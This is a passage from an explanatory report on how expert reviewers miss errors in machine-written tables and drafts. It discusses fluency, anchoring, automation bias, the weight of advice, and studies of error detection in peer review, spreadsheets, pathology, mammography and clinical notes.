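A tidy layout may likewise help a reviewer catch some errors and miss others. When the decimal points line up, a value ten times too large sticks out of the column, so reviewers probably catch more slipped decimals. But a tidy layout doesn't expose errors within the expected range, and if it makes the whole table feel reliable, the reviewer may look up fewer figures. An experiment that counted all errors together could find no effect of layout because the two effects cancelled out.

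### Longer explanations

Language models rarely produce a table without text around it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how such text affects trust. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the short trivia questions.

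One experiment varied the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the added text had no effect on whether the answer was right.

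The longer text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones either. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that participants rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, a difference that could easily be noise. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

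Checks with these scores are very weak. If ratings of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a score of 0.54 means the catch rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most about 6 percentage points, whatever the cut-off. At a score of 0.75, the maximum gap is about 37 points.

The participants were not specialists, and the questions were hard for them. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. An expert reviewing work in her own field should do better. The models are also old now, but that matters less because the result is about readers.

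The study is often relevant to discussions of fluency, but length is different from fluency, since a 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word one. People may have trusted the longer explanation because it appeared to contain reasons, and the same would apply to the written justifications in EduPanel.

"I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' default explanations. An ordinary results table has no such cue, because a number the model copied from the trial report looks the same as one it made up.

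### Testing fluency on a table

The experiments support a small effect of visual ease on judged truth, a larger effect of repetition, and a strong tendency to miss errors that resemble the truth. The claim that a language model's fluent writing makes experts miss wrong numbers rests on these findings and on an assumption about how experts review tables. A related concern is that fluent models increase automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's output despite evidence against it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this concern plausible but "not tested directly in the studies identified". Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim for a complete list, so a direct test may exist elsewhere.

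Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, describe asking ChatGPT to write a short review of placenta percreta, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The list of points they gave it included the unsafe conclusion that well-prepared secondary hospitals could manage such cases. The review read well and all nine references were appropriate, but it repeated that conclusion. The three physicians suggest that fluent output may reduce scrutiny, but they did not test whether readers missed the error and offer the idea for future research.

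Experts may also miss errors for a simpler reason: checking takes effort. Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Someone reviewing a table may accept a number because looking it up would take ten minutes, and she might do the same if the table were poorly formatted.

If easier reading makes every number seem more acceptable by 0.13 standard deviations, the effect found for coloured text, a rough calculation puts the fall in EduPanel's catch rate at 44% to about 39%, and in its false-alarm rate at 10% to about 8%. In a table where 5% of the numbers are wrong, the share of errors among the approved numbers would rise only from 3.2% to 3.4%. With the 0.37 found for repetition, the catch rate would fall to 30%, and 3.7% of the approved numbers would be wrong. These effects were measured on trivia and may not be the same size for tables, but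 if they are, a plain layout would remove far fewer errors than looking up more of the numbers.

An experiment could directly measure how presentation affects scrutiny. Researchers would plant errors in a results table and produce two versions with the same numbers in the same cells. One version would have aligned columns and clear type, and the other would have uneven spacing and faint grey type. Each reviewer would see only one version and mark every number they wanted to look up. The researchers would record how long each reviewer took and calculate separate catch rates for decimal slips and for errors that stay within the expected range.

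Precision needs a separate test, because rounding changes the numbers. If the true value is 15.2% and the planted error is 15.4%, both round to 15% and the error disappears, so planted errors would have to be large enough to survive rounding. Explanatory text would also need its own test, comparing the same table alone, with a short note, and with a long note.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 44% to 39%, such a study would need about 1,500 judgements of planted errors for each version. If each reviewer checked one table with ten errors, that would take at least 150 reviewers per version, whereas EduPanel had 12 experts. It would take more if some reviewers were consistently better at catching errors than others.

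The false-alarm rate would show what kind of problem fluency causes. If the neat version lowered both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, reviewers would just be less inclined to flag numbers, and asking them to flag more could restore the catch rate, though it would mean more lookups. If it lowered only the catch rate, reviewers would be worse at telling wrong numbers from right ones, and flagging more would not fix that.

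## How a number on the page pulls an expert's estimate

In the calculations so far, we assumed that the reviewer knows what to expect before she looks at a number. Usually she reads the number first, and her expectation can shift towards it. Psychologists call this **anchoring**.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

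*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements from anchoring studies. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, and it stays large after a correction for publication bias. The effect seems to be weaker or absent when people just happen to see a number. This exception is unlikely to help reviewers, because checking whether a number is plausible means asking whether it is too high or too low, much as Tversky and Kahneman asked their participants to do.

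### Anchoring, related biases and good advice

Automation bias concerns the acceptance of a machine's output, whether or not that output is a number. Anchoring can occur with a number from any source, and someone who rejects the number as too high may still give a higher estimate than she would have given without it. **Confirmation bias** is the tendency to look for and favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs.

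Suppose the reviewer of the invented drug trial expects 40% of the placebo patients to report a side effect, and the figure in the table is 52%. If she then raises her estimate to about 46%, the table may have anchored her. If she approves 52% even though the figure in the trial report on her desk is 41%, that is automation bias. If she already expected 52% and doesn't open the report because the table matches her estimate, that is confirmation bias.

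Moving towards someone else's number is often sensible. If an expert and a machine make independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their two estimates has an error about 29% smaller than either. More generally, if the expert's errors have standard deviation *s* and the machine's have standard deviation *m*, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the machine's number is

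*s*² / (*s*² + *m*²).

A reviewer should give a weight of 0.2 to a number from a machine whose errors are twice as large as her own, and no weight to a fabricated number unrelated to the true value. She can't apply the formula to a single cell of a table, because she doesn't know which kind of number it contains.

### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far people move with the **weight of advice**:

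weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward a suggested number. It is 0 for someone who ignores the suggestion and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. A reviewer who estimates 40%, sees a suggestion of 52% and revises her estimate to 46% has a weight of (46 − 40) / (52 − 40), or 0.5. If the true rate is 41%, the suggestion has increased her error from 1 percentage point to 5.

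*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 0.3 for the weight people give to other people's advice. It also cites a study of advice from algorithms that found a weight of 0.45, and another that found 0.54 when general practitioners estimated cancer risk with an AI's help.

Anchoring also weakens the plausibility check. In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged any value more than 10 points from what she expected. If she expects 40%, she flags 52%. But if seeing 52% moves her expectation to 46%, the figure is only 6 points away and passes. With a weight of 0.5, a number has to be more than 20 points from her original expectation before she flags it, which is four standard deviations instead of two. Her catch rate for 3-point errors falls from 8.5% to almost zero. She would still flag a decimal slip that turned 40% into 4%. Real reviewers are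 less mechanical, but the calculation shows how a moderate pull can make the check miss all but the largest errors.

### Estate agents, judges and auditors

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and estate agents tour a house and estimate its value. The researchers varied the listing price, and both groups' estimates rose with it. According to a column on interest.co.nz that appears to describe this experiment, 81% of the agents said the listing price had no effect on their decision, compared with 63% of the amateurs.

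In *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to value a flat from a short description. Their valuations averaged 217,000 Polish złoty, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The researchers then sent other property professionals the same description with a proposed price six standard deviations below or above that average. The 90 people who saw 139,000 złoty valued the flat at 195,882 on average, and the 80 who saw 295,000 valued it at 267,508. The gap between these two averages is 46% of the gap between the proposed prices, a ratio known as the anchoring index. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* found an index of 67% among estate agents.

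Kazak and colleagues found no correlation between experience and valuation error, and conclude that professional experience doesn't protect against anchoring, but their test could easily have missed such protection. They counted overestimates as positive errors and underestimates as negative ones. If experienced people had resisted the price they were shown, their valuations would have been higher than less experienced people's in one group and lower in the other, which could leave no correlation overall.

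A proposed price may contain real information about a flat, so some of the shift toward it could be reasonable. The sentencing experiments with German legal professionals used numbers that deserved much less weight. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, about 36% of the difference between the demands.

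*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the same three researchers, tested the effect of sentencing demands presented as random, in experiments that Englich describes in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation. The instructions said that the demand was a random number. The participants stated whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had seen nine months chose longer sentences than those who had seen three. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing loaded dice. Although 79% of them called the number irrelevant to their decision, it still influenced their sentences.

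The result obtained with dice is hard to explain by people taking the number as a hint. Another explanation is that comparing a case with a number makes people think of reasons why the number might be right, and those reasons are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. The judges considered whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, which is very close to what a reviewer asks in a plausibility check, so the check may itself produce some of the anchoring.

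Across these studies, experienced judges were influenced as strongly as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their sentences. Anchoring also occurs in courts outside Germany. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found, among other effects, that judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months instead of years.

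An auditor is in a similar position when she estimates what an account balance should be with the client's unaudited figure in front of her. Englich lists a 1981 study of auditors by Joyce and Biddle among those in which professional experience did not reduce anchoring. An unaudited balance probably influences her estimate, since even a dice throw can act as an anchor. But an auditor can compare a balance with invoices and bank statements, while a judge's sentence is partly a matter of discretion. The sentencing results therefore apply best to an auditor or reviewer who judges the number without opening the records.

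### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues used numbers from a working AI system to test experts who were estimating tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, so an overestimate can lead a laboratory to trust a false negative result. Pathologists normally estimate the percentage by eye because counting the cells, though more accurate, takes too long.

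The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own, then estimated it again two weeks later with the AI's figure on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

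The AI's advice helped overall, reducing the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts therefore seem to have had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but they still moved almost a third of the way towards advice that was worse than their own estimate.

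These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made the second estimate without the AI. Experts give somewhat different answers when they look at an image again, and if the first estimate was far off, the second will tend to be closer to the truth and therefore often closer to the AI's figure. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, the experts' and the AI's errors each have a standard deviation of 15 points, and an expert's errors in the two rounds are unrelated. The same statistical model would then give the AI a weight of 0.42 even if every expert ignored it. If half of the variance in an expert's errors carried over to the second round, the weight would be 0.21. Experts probably do repeat many of their errors on the same image, so much of the 0.44 may reflect the AI's influence, but we can't tell how much from this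 experiment. The property and sentencing studies avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the numbers at random.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the experts changed their minds about whether a sample had the 25% tumour cell content needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert replaced their first judgement with the AI's. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI still reduced the average error across all the estimates.

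Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. The share of correct judgements that the AI overturned is higher, because the 560 include cases where the expert was already wrong or the AI was right. For illustration, suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and three-quarters of the experts' first judgements on those images were correct. Wrong advice could then have overturned 105 correct judgements, and it would have overturned 36% of them.

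Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points under time pressure, but this could be chance because the cases were few and the errors varied widely. Across all estimates, the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. Some of that increase may be a statistical artefact, since hurried first estimates are noisier and so predict the second estimate less well.

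More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance, measured by a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. Relying less would protect an expert from bad advice but also lead her to make less use of good advice. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the results at the lower end of the experience range are very uncertain. Reliance was slightly lower when participants were more confident in their first estimate, and higher when they were more confident in their final one. The experts' confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI's figure. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, or being confident may have made them more willing to agree.

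### When the machine repeats the expert's error

Wrong advice is hardest to detect when the expert has already made the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same experiment, examines cases where the expert's first estimate was wrong by more than five points. When the AI erred in the same direction and was within 15 points of the expert, its figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, its weight was 0.43 and the expert's was 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI's figure was close to their own wrong estimate (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

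The comparison is imperfect. The group with distant advice includes cases where the AI was right, and the researchers kept only cases where the final estimate was also wrong, which leaves out experts who noticed the shared error and corrected it. The influence of two numbers is also hard to separate when they are close together. Still, Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong decision that an AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the study's errors.

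People trust agreement because it is normally good evidence. Suppose an expert and a model each judge whether a sample is above the 25% threshold, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so a judgement they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. Now suppose each is still right 80% of the time, but the same image features tend to mislead them both, so both are wrong 12% of the time. Both are then right 72% of the time, and a judgement they agree on has an 86% chance of being right, not much better than either alone. A model that learned from the same literature as the expert is likely to share some of her errors.

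When the machine's number matches the expert's own estimate, she has no reason to look further. If both estimate 50% when the truth is 30%, the weight of advice can't be calculated either, because its formula divides by the difference between the advice and her initial estimate, which is zero. Rosbach and colleagues had to leave out cases where the expert's two estimates and the AI's were identical. Only a source independent of both the expert and the model, such as an actual cell count, can expose the error.

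### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The most often cited experiment on automation bias in experts is from 2023. As Sánchez describes it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a finding is, and showed them a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

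| Experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the drop from 60 percentage points to 37. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and told the radiologists that they came from a newly developed AI product. These suggestions were wrong far more often than those from systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The results are therefore good evidence that experts can follow wrong advice, but a poor estimate of how often they do so at work.

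The label "AI" may matter less than the advice itself. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A machine can also mislead by omission. In another study, an AI failed to mark some cancers. Ten breast-screening readers found 71% of these on their own, but only 39% when they used the AI. A reviewer who uses a tool to highlight suspicious cells in a table may likewise check the other cells less carefully.

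### Estimating before looking

One remedy is for the reviewer to write down her own estimate before she sees the machine's number. Someone has to hide the numbers from her, and at 30 seconds per estimate, a table of 200 numbers would take her 100 minutes before she had checked anything. In practice she could do this only for the few figures that matter most.

There is little evidence that estimating first works. Studies that measure the weight of advice require an initial estimate, so their participants had all given a number before they saw the advice, and they still moved towards the advice. The pathologists had also recorded their own estimates, but two weeks earlier, and they may not have remembered them. The EduPanel experts scored each video first and still missed more than half of the planted errors. None of these studies compared people who estimated first with people who did not,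 so they don't show how much the first estimate helped. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI, but presents this as an untested proposal.

Estimating first would probably work best if the reviewer also decided in advance how large a difference would make her check the source. In the drug trial, she would write down "40%, look up anything below 30% or above 50%". If she then saw 52%, she would have to look it up, even if the figure had begun to seem reasonable. She would not need to decide how much weight to give it, because the trial report gives the actual figure.

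Making an independent estimate can at best remove the effect of anchoring from a reviewer's plausibility check, and she would still miss most small errors. It doesn't catch an error she shares with the machine, and it may even make her more confident in the wrong number because her own estimate matches it.

Simpler remedies have done little. According to Englich, anchoring persists even when people want to be accurate or have been warned about it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training.

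Adding other numbers may help more. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki, who combined studies of anchoring in legal decisions, as suggesting that seeing several salient numbers limits the effect. *Combined anchoring* (2021), an experiment with 475 German law students, found that the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations both influenced the sentences students chose, whichever came first. The results fit best with the explanation that each number influenced different people. A reviewer could, for example, look at the rates from three earlier trials beside the new one. But those rates would also pull her towards the usual result, and might lead her to doubt a correct but unusual one.

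Estimating first can't help when the reviewer has no independent basis for an estimate. Suppose a report says that 8,412 records remained after a program removed duplicates, and the correct number is 8,142. Expertise in medicine or finance won't help her predict this number. If she writes down a wide range, both numbers fall inside it, and if she writes down a narrow one, she is about as likely to flag the right number as the wrong one. The formula for the best weight also implies that when her uncertainty is very large compared with the machine's usual error, she should adopt the machine's number almost entirely. Her approval then adds no information about whether the number is correct. To check it, she has to count the records or read the program's log.

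## How often reviewers catch errors, and what lowers the rate

Long before language models existed, researchers planted errors in documents and counted how many the readers caught. Those experiments give a baseline for how well people review human-written documents. Some of the catch rates are far below the EduPanel experts' 44%, and the best are somewhat above it.

### Journal reviewers

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, its editors ask outside experts to look for faults in it. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to print, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. *Peer review*, Smith's 1997 editorial about the conference where they first presented the results, reports that 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Reviewers did no better when the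 researchers hid the authors' names or asked for signed reviews.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a later, larger experiment in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received a series of three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. All the errors were flaws in method, not wrong numbers. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can put the healthier ones in the same group.

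These rates may understate how many errors the reviewers could detect. They were advising an editor on whether to publish, so a reviewer who had found two fatal flaws had little reason to look for seven more. Schroter, Black and colleagues raise this possibility in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier report on the same trial. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection lacked that reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation.

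Reviewers who attended a one-day workshop and those who worked through a self-study package both found about three of the nine major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. About six months later, the benefit was no longer clear.

### Readers looking for wrong numbers

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) provides the closest baseline for how often reviewers catch errors in a results table. In the study, 260 people, from medical students to professors, examined the tables and figures of one published stem-cell trial for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. The trial report contained 39 discrepancies, none of them planted. In one table, oxygen uptake went from 1546 to 1539 ml per minute, but the report gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The report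 also included follow-up examinations of patients who had already died.

The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies. Of the readers, 62% found none, and 82% missed even the most frequently noticed one. The scoring was generous, since anyone who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all the discrepancies of that type in that table.

Half of the readers were medical students, and the median reader spent only 20 minutes on the paper. Readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes did slightly better, finding 11.5% of the errors. All the readers reviewed the same paper, which was unusually bad, so the exact percentages may not apply to other reports.

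Cole and colleagues told the readers to look for discrepancies and afterwards asked what they had been doing. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had been comparing the treatment groups or working out what the results implied. A reviewer with a machine-written table is likely to do the same, because she usually wants to know whether the drug worked.

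Finding these errors did not require the raw data, so a wrong number that is consistent with everything else on the page should be even harder to catch by reading.

### Spreadsheet inspectors

People do better with spreadsheets. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average catch rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In most of this research, the experimenters planted the errors, and real mistakes might be harder to find. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, tested this with spreadsheets containing mistakes that students had made while projecting a company's income. Other students found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, so the planted errors were apparently not much easier to find.

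Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 experiment by Anderson in which 65 people, who averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, inspected one spreadsheet. They caught 57% of the formulas that covered the wrong range of cells, but only 32% of them caught a typing error in the data. A reader can find a faulty formula by working through it, but a mistyped figure looks like any other. The 32% rate is probably more relevant to reviewing machine-written numbers, because a finished table has no formulas to work through.

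One likely reason spreadsheet inspectors did better than the readers of the stem-cell paper is that they took more time. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on controls for financial spreadsheets, mentions an experiment in which students spent about 45 minutes checking a spreadsheet with about 20 different formulas, or more than two minutes per formula. It also cites a study of software inspection in which people who read 50 lines of code an hour found faults in 1.6% of the lines, while people who read 200 lines an hour found them in 0.6%. The slower readers may have had code with more faults, but several other studies found the same pattern.

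Extra reviewers help less than one might expect. In the same spreadsheet experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. If each person's misses were independent, three people would together find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. In one experiment that Panko cites, experienced users worked faster but found no more errors.

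*Sarbanes-Oxley* recommends glancing over a spreadsheet's results to see whether they are reasonable, since this takes almost no effort, but not relying on it alone. The paper calls this check a "whiskey cure", after the joke that whiskey is the most popular of the things that don't cure a cold. Someone who finds two errors this way feels good at finding errors, and someone who finds none concludes that there are none. Both may be wrong, because people never learn about the errors they missed.

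### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately correct any given error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* gives the average physician's miss rate as 66.6%, so the average physician caught about a third of the errors. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

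Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed signs of an emergency: a possible blood clot, and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug. None of the errors, as described, was a wrong number, so the study is evidence about how physicians review AI drafts in general, and only indirect evidence about how they review numbers.

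For each wrong draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits, and at least four others edited it but did not fix the error. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those four or more reviews as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. That was reasonable overall, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, but it didn't help them pick out the other four. The study had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some of them might have missed the blood clot too, so we can't tell from the miss rate how much harm the drafts did.

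Careful review can also take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. If so, physicians who use the tool to save time have a strong reason to skim.

### How much clinicians say they check

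Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026 (*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026). Of the 126 people whose answers they analysed, 56 used generative AI at least once a week to write clinical documents such as referral letters. These regular users said they verified an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line. Almost two-thirds of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient, such as a wrong dose.

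The 70% is the users' own estimate, and nobody watched them work. The question also didn't specify what they compared each line with. A doctor who reads every line and considers whether it sounds right could honestly answer that she verifies everything, though this is only a plausibility check in the terms used here.

A clinician who verified 70% of outputs at random would catch only 70% of the errors, even if verification never missed one. If verification caught a third of the errors in the outputs checked, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, the clinician would catch about 23% of all errors. Clinicians could do better by verifying the outputs most likely to be wrong, but the survey doesn't show how they chose what to check.

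Users who trusted the tools more tended to verify less, with a rank correlation of −0.31. Trust may lead people to check less, but checking less could also sustain their trust, because they would find fewer errors.

### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the **prevalence effect**. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, often before they had searched long enough to find one.

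Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer to a breast-screening clinic's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The clinic's radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A busy clinic differs from a test session in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

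To see how this could affect a reviewer of numbers, suppose she feels some suspicion about each number. Her suspicion varies from number to number, but on average it is two standard deviations stronger for wrong numbers than for right ones. She looks a number up when her suspicion passes some limit. As before, she considers a missed error ten times as bad as a needless lookup, and sets her limit accordingly.

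At first, one number in 20 is wrong, so her threshold is a likelihood ratio of 1.9, the same as in the drug-trial example. She catches 75% of the errors and looks up 9% of the correct numbers. With a better model, only one number in 500 is wrong. The odds that a number is right are now 499 to 1, so the threshold rises to 49.9 and she catches 17% of the errors. The table gives the results for 10,000 numbers.

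| Share of numbers that are wrong | Her limit | Wrong numbers | Caught | Missed | Correct numbers looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Set for 1 in 20 | 500 | 376 | 124 | 886 |
| 1 in 500 | Still set for 1 in 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 931 |
| 1 in 500 | Set for 1 in 500 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 16 |

The better model is still an improvement, because reviewers approve 17 wrong numbers instead of 124. But although it makes 25 times fewer errors, the approved numbers contain only about seven times fewer, because reviewers miss 83% of its errors, compared with 25% of the weaker model's.

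If the reviewer in the example kept her old limit, she would look up 931 correct numbers to find 15 wrong ones. By her own estimate of the costs, that would waste her time, so she isn't being lazy when she changes the limit. Keeping it would be justified only if she put the harm from a missed error higher. The volunteers' catch rate in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment fell much less, from 93% to 70%, so the 17% in the example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict how real reviewers will perform.

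The errors that a better model still makes may be harder to see than those in the example. In Sebo and Wang's tests of 2026 models, for instance, the only deviations were quartiles that followed a different definition. If wrong numbers looked only one standard deviation more suspicious than right ones, a reviewer with the stricter limit would catch almost none of the errors.

She would also get very little practice at finding errors. At one error in 500 numbers, about two-thirds of tables with 200 numbers contain no error, so she can correctly approve several in a row without finding anything. When she does miss an error, the table looks the same to her as the others. Biro and colleagues suspect that their physicians may have similarly become less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. Those drafts had an error rate of 4 in 18, far higher than a good model's, so if Biro and colleagues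 are right, reviewers of better drafts may do worse.

Knowing about the effect may not be enough to avoid it. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to keep searching carefully for rare targets, and most failed. Short practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback on misses did work. An organisation could try similar sessions with planted errors, though a method that works for searching pictures may not work for reading tables.

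### Dictated notes, where review worked

Human review sometimes removes most of the errors. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, physicians corrected only about a third of the wrong drafts.

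The result, which O'Kane and colleagues give in a single sentence, appears to come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues' 2018 study of 217 notes dictated by physicians, since 63.6% and 7.8% correspond to 138 and 17 notes out of 217. If so, the percentages are the shares of notes with at least one significant error, not the shares of statements that were wrong.

A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's draft of each note while listening to the recording, and then the physician who had dictated the note read and signed it. The error rate was 7.4% of words in the software's drafts, 0.4% after the transcriptionist's corrections, and 0.3% in the signed notes.

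Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from someone who could compare every word with its source. The physicians knew what they had said, but their review lowered the rate only slightly further. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had fewer errors left to find, and probably harder ones. Still, having produced the content oneself seems to help less than one might expect. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites a proofreading study in which people found 59% of the errors in their own text after 20 minutes, compared with 76% in someone else's. After two weeks, they did better on their own text.

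Other conditions favoured the transcriptionists. Roughly one word in 14 was wrong, which was often enough to keep them looking for errors. Correcting those errors was their whole job, and they had to go through the recording from start to finish. Many of the errors were presumably easy to see, because a wrongly transcribed word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. O'Kane and colleagues mention a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would notice that error without the recording. But if the software transcribes "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen", both doses may be reasonable, and only the recording can settle which one the doctor said. The study doesn't separate these influences, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

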